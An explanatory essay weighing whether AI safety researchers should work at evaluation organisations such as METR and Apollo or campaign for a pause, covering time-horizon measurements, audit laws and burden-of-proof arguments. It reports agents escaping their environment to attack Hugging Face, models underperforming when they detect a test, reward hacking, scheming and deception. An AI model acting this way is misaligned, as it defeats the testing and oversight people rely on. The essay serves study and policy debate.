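# Should AI safety researchers join evaluation organisations or campaign against AI development?

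## Evaluation organisations and campaigns against AI development

Researchers who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where to work. Some join evaluation organisations, bodies outside the AI companies that test AI models and assess how the companies manage risk. Others think this work helps the companies more than it restrains them. They favour direct opposition, which uses lobbying, public campaigns, protests or boycotts to try to stop or slow the development of advanced AI.

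Two job advertisements illustrate the choice. In *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, offered $286,000 to $503,000 a year to a strong software engineer who would run AI models on test tasks, check the results and write them up. In *(UK) Policy Advisor*, ControlAI, a nonprofit in London, offered £60,000 to £80,000 to someone who would brief members of parliament on the risk of human extinction from AI. A typical day at ControlAI might include emailing an MP's office, giving a briefing in Westminster before lunch and following up with three more offices. ControlAI requires no technical experience and discourages applicants who want to spend the day theorising and writing long reports. A machine learning researcher could therefore apply for either job, but a campaigner without engineering skills could apply only for the one at ControlAI.

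### The fear, and what "legitimacy" means

People in both jobs fear that humans will lose control of AI. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do most of what humans can do, and some are aiming for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Developers train such a system rather than writing its goals by hand, and METR warns that superficial attempts at training good behaviour can produce a model that flatters or deceives. A system that has its own goals and is more capable than the people overseeing it might resist correction. METR thinks this could happen without anyone wanting it, because decision-makers miss the danger or because they see it and fail to coordinate. Events could also move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious.

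Senior people inside the companies share the worry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) discusses his remark alongside an incident from the previous month, in which OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its model development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, in a statement that campaigners reprinted in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Figures like his are personal judgements, because nobody has a method for measuring such a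 probability.

An outside tester can add to a company's legitimacy, meaning its standing as a responsible developer of a dangerous technology, just by taking part. If a company lets testers in, publishes their findings in its release documents and keeps building at the same speed, the public and the government may believe that someone is supervising the company when nobody has the power to stop it. Critics of evaluation work call this harm a legitimacy cost.

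### The evaluation organisations

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, or an assessment of how a company manages the risks of its models. METR's best-known test measures what models can do. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To learn what a model tends to do, a tester might give it a chance to deceive its user and see whether it does. An assessment of a company might ask whether its monitoring would catch a model that misbehaved on the company's own computers.

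METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, with some public money from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses gifts from employees of the frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models. However, it does accept large amounts of free model use from these companies. They could not cut off METR's funding, but they could make its work much harder by withholding access to their models.

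In a typical week, a METR engineer connects a new model to a scaffold, software that lets the model act on a computer over many steps, then runs it on tasks and checks the transcripts for bugs. The results go into graphs and written conclusions for audiences including regulators and readers of system cards, the documents that companies issue with new models. The engineer also keeps in touch with contacts at the companies. METR acknowledges that its evaluations still lack the scale, reliability and speed needed for a fixed role in regulation.

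Apollo Research, in London, concentrates on scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its overseers. Its engineers run evaluation campaigns on models from the major companies every couple of weeks, according to *Apollo Research (AI Safety evals) is hiring across evals*, and the organisation sets its own research agenda and decides what to publish. Much of the testing happens before release. *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, an Apollo recruitment notice from 2025, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as partners. In November 2026, Apollo described a pilot at OpenAI with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff.

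In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as shareholder returns. Apollo argued that demand for safety testing would outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. The new company bought the old entity's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer and raised a first round of investment led by the venture firm 50Y. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and research. Apollo has also set up a product arm, which began with tools for monitoring AI coding agents and gives priority to companies at the frontier of building or using them. Its customers may therefore include firms whose models it tests. As a safeguard, Apollo reserved certain board seats for directors who are independent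 of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took the first of these seats. The future of the old nonprofit entity was still undecided at the time of the announcement.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with, by its own account, £66 million a year in taxpayer funding. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the government broke up that department in July 2026. Responsibility for the institute then moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's technical staff test leading models before and after release. AI Security Institute's *About* lists the questions they work on, such as how much a model helps with cyberattacks, how well a company's safeguards stop misuse, and whether a model could copy itself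 or evade control. They also build Inspect, free evaluation software that METR uses too. Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, for example, led a governance team at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer and then, in autumn 2026, its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

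The institute's staff say its purpose is to inform governments so that they can keep the public safe. But when the UK government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in 2025, ministers also promised that it would boost public confidence in AI and drive AI's uptake across the economy. Critics of evaluation work can cite this promise as a clear example of the legitimacy problem, although ministers' hopes for the institute are poor evidence of what its testers find or report.

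### The campaigns and their demands

Direct opposition covers groups that want quite different things, and a researcher who joins one of them is also choosing a demand.

ControlAI works through lawmakers. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, and to inform every relevant person in the democratic process and ask each for a public stance. In the United States, ControlAI recruits for a campaign to prohibit superintelligence, as in ControlAI's *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026). British parliamentarians sign a milder text, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, in which they praise specialised AI, warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation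 on the most powerful systems. Their signatures therefore show support for regulation but do not commit them to a ban.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent most of its history on theoretical research into how to make powerful AI safe. Its leaders came to doubt that such research could succeed in time, and they now argue for an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, made this case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

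PauseAI holds street protests and lobbies elected officials. It wants a halt to the training of more capable models, for a time or until conditions are met, and PauseAI's *AI not just coming for your job* puts the burden of proof on "the people doing the building". At a London march in February 2026, its British branch asked the heads of the leading companies to support a pause publicly, which PauseAI (2026) called a first step towards binding international regulation. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Pull the Plug, PauseAI's partner at the march, instead wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI should develop. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set up Pull the Plug in 2025. The marchers included illustrators worried about their livelihoods and people worried about extinction.

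Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, began 2026 by asking only that every major AI company's chief executive commit to pausing frontier development if every other major company credibly does the same, as quoted in Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). Under this plan, existing AI would stay in use and researchers would turn from training larger models to narrow applications and safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. By September the organisers' demands had grown to include a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules exist and a global treaty to limit AI capabilities, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). The marchers also called on staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to quit.

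A month later the group joined a national walkout organised by Irreplaceable under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's partners included National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement, and its appeal gave as much space to careers, privacy and local data centres as to survival. QuitGPT, a boycott that started in early 2026, asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers object mainly to OpenAI's political ties and its dealings with the US government, so a safety researcher who joined would have allies with different motives.

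StopAI seeks a permanent ban on superintelligence and accepts breaking the law to pursue it. Its members have blocked and occupied the approaches to OpenAI's offices. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded the group in 2024 after a quarrel within PauseAI over civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, says in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) that she "kicked them out". StopAI removed both founders in 2025, and its current leaders have committed it to nonviolence. After someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, PauseAI and StopAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member.

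Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in summer 2026 urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Few of them had left their jobs to campaign, which shows that people can want a slowdown without choosing to work in direct opposition to AI development.

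### How the dispute began

METR started as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, another Berkeley nonprofit. In 2022 it worked informally with Anthropic and OpenAI on what it calls the first independent safety evaluations. An early speciality was testing for autonomous replication, meaning whether a model can copy itself to other servers and obtain more computing power without human help. METR's *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus* credits the group with making that test a standard expectation. METR became a separate organisation and took its present name in late 2023. The UK institute also began in 2023, first as the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government launched it as an institute that November, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety.

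The campaigns began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The labs did not stop. In May, Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, taking the name from the letter, and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman notes that the Future of Life Institute has since become PauseAI's largest single funder.

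That September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI soon promised a similar one. A responsible scaling policy ties a company's safeguards to evaluation results. The company names a dangerous capability, such as serious help with building a biological weapon, and chooses tests that would reveal it. It also states the protections required once a model passes a set threshold. METR, which helped develop the idea, summed up the possible commitment at the time: if a model reaches capability threshold X, the company trains nothing larger until it has reached safety threshold Y.

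In that strict form, the policy is a conditional pause, meaning that development must stop once evaluations show a stated level of danger, until the company has shown that its safeguards are adequate. (Trazzi's marchers use the same phrase for a pause that depends on rival companies agreeing to it, regardless of test results.) Most major AI developers have since adopted policies of this general type, according to METR's *Careers*, but these began as voluntary promises, with thresholds that each company wrote and could change.

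Also in September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement whose donors had funded much of the early work on AI safety, ran a series of essays on whether to pause AI. Readers soon began comparing evaluations with a pause. One supporter of pausing thought the two differed mostly in timing, since an evaluation that finds a dangerous capability has to lead to a halt anyway. The supporter thought it was dangerous to wait for that finding, because nobody knew which capability would prove fatal. It was better to start early, because a halt would require laws, treaties, public support and the consent of thousands of staff, all of which would take time to arrange. A defender of evaluations replied that each round of testing reduces the uncertainty and produces findings that can persuade sceptics, himself included. Someone else proposed setting the threshold so low that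 even a clumsy attempt at deception by a model would trigger a slowdown.

Other readers cared less about whether governments could enforce a pause. They valued the campaign for attaching a moral stigma to reckless development and for showing the public that people who spoke of extinction meant it. A sceptic answered that no country would give up the wealth and military power expected from AI over a danger that nobody had yet measured.

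Supporters of the two positions still disagree on four questions, and evidence on each has accumulated since 2023. The questions are whether evaluators can publish findings that companies don't want made public, whether evaluations have changed what companies and governments do, whether protests and lobbying have done so, and where one more researcher would make the most difference, given the people and money already at work on each side.

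## The case for joining an evaluation organisation

People who join an evaluation organisation rely on a theory of change, meaning the steps by which they expect their work to achieve its goal. In this theory, a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, a trusted outsider reports the finding, and a company, a government or the public acts on it.

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) gives the fullest account of this chain. Apollo thought outside auditors could assess a training run before it starts, judge who should have access to a model, check a company's defences against theft and examine how its leaders make decisions, as well as test finished models. METR's mission, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, is to develop scientific methods for assessing catastrophic risks and to help companies,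 policymakers and the public make better decisions about AI. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR set out to produce the first comprehensive assessment of loss-of-control risk across the industry.

The UK AI Security Institute has a more direct route to lawmakers because it is part of the government it informs. It also houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations support the report.

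### From a test to a decision

Evaluators control only part of the chain.

| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Getting access to the model or to company records | The company, unless the model is already public |
| Designing and running the tests | The evaluator |
| Interpreting the results | The evaluator |
| Publishing the findings | The evaluator for public models, often jointly with the company for unreleased ones |
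| Delaying, restricting or changing the model | The company, or a government with the legal power to intervene |

In 2023 auditors could only make recommendations, which companies were free to ignore, and Apollo wrote that "there is not much point in doing audits" if the recommendations never lead to action. Its plan therefore assumed that governments would eventually require outside audits and specify what a company must do after a worrying result. Apollo also wanted regulators to choose the auditors, because companies choosing their own would drive down the cost of audits and, with it, their quality. Critics of evaluation work think the plan fails at this final step, where audit results are supposed to lead to action.

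Some of the benefits Apollo expected do not depend on legislation. A company that knows an audit is coming may take more care beforehand, and an audit that delays a model gives safety researchers more time. Demonstrating a striking capability, such as hacking better than any human, might persuade governments to require safety measures or even to slow AI progress generally. Apollo also hoped that audits would make AI a safer investment and raise public trust in it, so that its benefits would spread. For a campaigner who wants less investment in AI, making it safer to invest in is a reason not to join an evaluation organisation.

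### Why measure first?

A rule that depends on how dangerous a model is needs some way to find out. Anthropic, for example, has promised stronger security and monitoring once its AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Its August 2026 risk report said that its models had not reached that point, and it invited METR to check. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on easily measured tasks. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.)

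Without a measurement of this kind, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the promise applied yet. But METR thought the true speed-up might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, a range that extends well to either side of Anthropic's threshold. So the best outside measurement so far was too imprecise to show whether the speed-up had reached that threshold.

Some rules can be enforced without testing what a model can do. For example, a government could cap the computing power used in a training run, and inspectors would count computations rather than judge the model's abilities. Apollo listed checking such caps among the jobs an auditor might do. The argument that AI can't be regulated unless its abilities can be measured is therefore strongest for a conditional pause and weaker for an outright ban.

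Evaluators also argue that a law passes more easily if people who can enforce it already exist. A legislator who proposes compulsory testing has to explain who would do it. METR tests unreleased models partly to learn what they can do and partly to pilot arrangements for outside evaluators. Apollo expected that a pool of competent auditors would let regulators write and introduce standards quickly. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, worries that too few people can do the work, according to Business Standard. If she is right, a law requiring outside audits could fail for lack of auditors, and each trained evaluator makes that less likely, whatever their tests find. It is unclear how much the supply of evaluators sways legislators, and a company could cite voluntary testing as a reason not to pass a law at all.

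Another argument is that outside evaluators' findings are easier to trust. Apollo reasoned that outside auditors have less to gain from a quick release than company staff, who may also go easy on colleagues to avoid delaying them. Outsiders who test models from several companies can also compare them. Campaigners may be just as independent of the companies, but people may trust their findings less because they know which conclusion campaigners want.

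The reaction to METR's findings on Anthropic gives this argument some support. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called METR's report the most influential new evidence behind a sharp rise in alarm among AI safety experts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was exasperated that people had waited for METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. His complaint suggests that people took a company's statement more seriously once outsiders had checked it.

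However, many of those who changed their minds were already worried about AI, and they belong to a small circle. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who has given some of the starkest warnings, is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. People outside the circle were harder to convince. One sceptic said the report "is missing too much", because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. OpenAI then published richer data about its own research and, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in the rate of progress.

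Finally, experts need test results to judge how much time is left. A ten-year research programme makes very little sense if dangerous systems are two years away. After METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that the "intelligence explosion" (a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves itself) would come in 2027 after all. Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Mother Jones notes that even most people who fear an AI catastrophe expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. The evaluators' measurements have clearly changed forecasts, though the forecasts may still be wrong.

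### Beth Barnes on risk and oversight

Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she started METR. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she argued that even a 1% chance of an AI takeover would be too high. She expected most people to agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner is not worth "a whole-number percent risk" of destroying civilisation. Many campaigners would say the same, so someone can work at METR without thinking the AI companies are taking an acceptable risk.

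She also thought the companies were testing at the wrong time. Most outside testing happened shortly before a model's public release, but Barnes wanted a company to begin before it trained the model. It would assess how close its most capable existing model was to each danger threshold and work out which safeguards would be ready by when. It would then decide how large a step the next training run could safely take, and test again partway through to check its predictions.

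She reasoned that much of the danger begins once the model exists. Someone could steal it, or staff could misuse it if internal controls were poor. The company would also have spent an enormous sum on the model, and its researchers would be eager to use it. A public release, however, is fairly easy to reverse unless the company has let anyone download the model and run it themselves. Releasing the model also lets outside experts examine it and raise the alarm.

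Barnes concluded, in what she called "a bit of a hot take", that tests that delay a release could do harm, because the company might use the delay to build something still more capable on top of a model that no outsider had seen. She most wanted to avoid a widening gap between the models a company has internally and the models that anyone has meaningfully overseen. METR's work at Anthropic the next year went some way towards preventing that, because the evidence included test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. But her proposal also needs somebody with the power to stop a training run, and METR doesn't have that power.

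### What a test result can show

When a model completes a dangerous task under fair conditions, testers know that it has the capability. A failure is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but the task may also be broken, or the testers may have given the model poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform on purpose. Apollo therefore wrote in 2023 that audits could at best prove the presence of dangerous capabilities, not their absence.

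METR tries to rule out ordinary reasons why a model's score might not reflect its ability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first run a new model on a small practice set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then give the model six attempts at each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. The process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment and tasks break.

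Better instructions cannot fix the problem of a model that recognises the test. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that some evaluations would give the same result for a weak model as for a dangerous one that chose to do badly, so the result cannot help the tester tell which one they have. She did not think OpenAI's o1, a new model at the time, was likely to be hiding its abilities, but she worried that the tests could not have shown whether it was.

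Models have since become more aware that they are being tested. In October 2025 the International AI Safety Report (2025) warned that models were increasingly likely to show awareness of an evaluation and change their answers in response. A year later OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and the two models scored similarly on most of its alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz treats the similar scores as a sign of lost ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. That seems fair, because a good score is less reassuring when the model is more likely to know it is being tested.

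Testers can also look inside the model instead of relying only on its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper that Apollo Research helped write and lists in its *All Science Papers*, argued for this kind of access. Testers hope to learn why a model behaved as it did, so that they can predict what it would do in situations that no test covers. In its 2023 theory of change, Apollo considered the available tools too limited to provide convincing guarantees.

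Another weakness of well-known tests is that companies can train models to pass them. Even a company that never trains on a test may end up keeping the models that pass, including any that pass by deception. Apollo suggested holding some tests in reserve and using them rarely.

### The time horizon

METR's test of task length shows both how useful evaluations can be and how quickly they lose their usefulness. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

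The people METR times have about five years' relevant experience on average. METR averages their successful attempts at each task and fits a curve to the model's results on the same tasks. In simplified form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If b were 1, for example, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

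The horizon measures how hard a task is, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, so a model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do half of all two-hour jobs. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer with no background knowledge of the project. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

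METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours of human work on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR had earlier found a doubling time of around seven months over six years. The horizon grows tenfold in a year at the new rate, compared with roughly threefold at the old one. If the faster trend held, models would reach a month of human work (about 167 hours) in nine or ten months rather than a year and a half. Forecasters watch the measure closely because of differences like this.

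The full title of the November post adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Most tasks in METR's original set took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026), so there were fewer and fewer that the best models failed. In May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours on its existing task set was unreliable. The new set includes much longer tasks, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times for them are mostly estimates. Timing people properly on week-long tasks would mean paying several experts for a week's work on each one.

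*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how an uncertain measurement can affect a forecast. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because METR had just estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the figure for a model released two and a half months earlier. That estimate had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November the figure was 27 hours, close to the prediction she had abandoned, although METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

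Outside researchers have tested the measure too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months.

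A more serious doubt is whether success on tidy tasks carries over to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a horizon of roughly two or three hours on OpenAI's real work, about a tenth of METR's latest figure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. The investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do on real research tasks, and that the gap is growing.

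METR has started to test work that a computer cannot mark. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has only a few tasks like these, so it cannot yet say how fast models are improving at them. Progress on these tasks matters for estimating how much time is left, because AI that could do research without people would have to choose what to investigate as well as write the code.

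### The value of tests that cannot certify safety

Evaluators do not claim that their tests prove a model is safe. Apollo argues that an audit can be worthwhile without catching everything, since a company might otherwise have released the dangerous models it does catch. Tests also give researchers more than one attempt at alignment. A company can find a fault during training, try a remedy and test again, whereas without tests it might learn that its model was misaligned only when the model caused a disaster. Apollo accepts that this fails if capabilities jump so suddenly that a model can deceive evaluators on every test at once.

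An inconclusive result can also be useful. The International AI Safety Report describes how several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests had not ruled out that the models would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, although no test had proved that they would.

The value of an imperfect test depends heavily on whether the rules require proof of danger or proof of safety. A company that may go ahead until somebody proves its model is dangerous benefits from every weakness in the tests, whereas one that must first show its model is safe has to wait because of those weaknesses. Evaluators can recommend the stricter rule, but they cannot impose it.

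They have also begun to collect evidence that does not depend on how a model behaves in a test. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. They studied how the agents behaved over several days as hundreds of them joined the attack.

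## The case that evaluation work helps AI companies

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy of briefing lawmakers, has made the fullest case against evaluation work. He still advises ControlAI and recommends it to donors as an alternative to evaluations, so he has an interest in the outcome. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he and Connor Leahy founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture in 2022.

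In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) complained that people who feared extinction kept inventing clever projects that spared them from telling the public about the risk. Later that year he argued that evaluations do harm, that nobody should put more money into them, and that it might be right to stop them altogether. He gave three reasons: the evaluators' theory of change depends on laws that don't exist, outside testing moves the burden of proof from the companies to the public, and evaluators depend on the companies they assess.

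### The missing laws

Apollo's plan relied on future laws that would require audits and action on their results. Alfour answered that no such laws existed. He was astonished that people cared so much more about audits than about passing those laws. He also knew of no model that a company had held back because of an outside evaluation.

Several people replied that he had the facts wrong. They cited the European Union's AI Act, whose code of practice calls for outside evaluation of the most serious risks, and state laws in California, New York and Texas. One thought evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such laws passed, but did not explain how.

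Their answer is stronger now that Illinois has become the first US state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports. The law, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, if the developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and the company must publish a redacted version of the audit report.

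Apollo's other assumption, that companies would have to act on a worrying result, has proved less accurate. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The company writes that framework and can change it, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A company with a dangerous model could therefore pass its audit if the framework allowed the model. The law does make the framework binding, so a company whose framework says that training stops at a certain threshold would break the law by continuing. But the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered.

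Two California laws signed in September 2026 require AI auditors to register from 2029 but don't require companies to be audited, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. A company that chooses an audit may reduce its legal liability for harm. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws: "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." Days after the laws were signed, the governor ordered officials to speed up the timetable and raised the possibility of placing state-approved auditors inside frontier AI companies.

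Alfour was wrong that no regulation exists. But he also made the more important point that nobody has to hold back a model because of what an auditor finds, and that is still true under both states' audit laws.

### Who has to prove what

Any rule about a dangerous product has to determine what happens when nobody knows whether the product is safe. Two possible rules for AI models differ only in how they handle that uncertainty.

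| What the evidence shows | "Proceed unless shown dangerous" | "Stop unless shown safe" |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | Stop | Stop |
| Nobody can tell | Proceed | Stop |
| The model is safe | Proceed | Proceed |

The middle row is the usual case for AI because tests can't rule out a dangerous capability. The choice of rule may therefore matter more than the quality of the tests.

American drug law moved from a mixture of these rules to the stricter one. In 1937 an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. But an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency intervened, so if the FDA's reviewer was unsure and did nothing, the drug went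 on sale.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad were prescribing for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years*. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, thought the company's safety data were incomplete and refused to approve the drug, despite heavy pressure from the company. She had to object to keep it off the market, but could do so without proving it was harmful. In 1961 doctors began to link thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children worldwide.

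In 1962, Congress required companies to show through well-controlled trials that a new drug was both safe and effective, and they could no longer sell it until the FDA approved it. The FDA later found that about a third of the new drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work. That figure reflects the lack of a general requirement to prove effectiveness more than it reflects the 60-day rule.

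Alfour thinks evaluators wrongly accept that a company may keep developing AI until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Leading experts have already warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. Alfour considers that disagreement reason enough to stop. He thinks a company that wants to continue should have to prove beyond doubt that its research will not kill everyone.

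*Shifting the burden of proof* (2023) makes a similar argument about AI, also using the FDA as its model. It adds that the burden should fall on companies because they have more money, more expertise and better access to their models than any outside auditor. It also mentions people who thought a company should be free to release a model as long as ARC Evals (now METR) could find nothing wrong with it, so some people did hold the attitude Alfour attacks. But the essay is enthusiastic about much of the work on evaluations and argues only for changing what follows from an inconclusive result.

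The principle also has support outside the campaigns. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that in high-risk industries with mature risk management, the developer or manufacturer bears the burden of proof. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration similarly says in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that those who put AI systems into the world should be responsible for proving that the systems can be trusted.

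Defenders of evaluations answer that evaluators did not choose the default. In countries such as the United States and Britain, a new product is generally legal until lawmakers restrict it, so anyone who wants a restriction has to make the case for one. This rebuts the charge that evaluators moved the burden of proof onto the public, because the burden was there before they started. METR has also argued for stricter rules. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises, as Barnes does, treating a model as completely safe until its release. Thalidomide shows that a product can do harm before regulators approve it. While seeking approval in the United States, the company had given the drug to nearly 20,000 American patients without the FDA's knowledge, and the agency later identified 17 cases of birth defects in the country.

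The answer is weaker for the responsible scaling policies that METR helped to develop. Under such a policy, the burden of proof passes to the company only once its model reaches the danger threshold, which the company itself sets. Alfour's description fits any model below that threshold.

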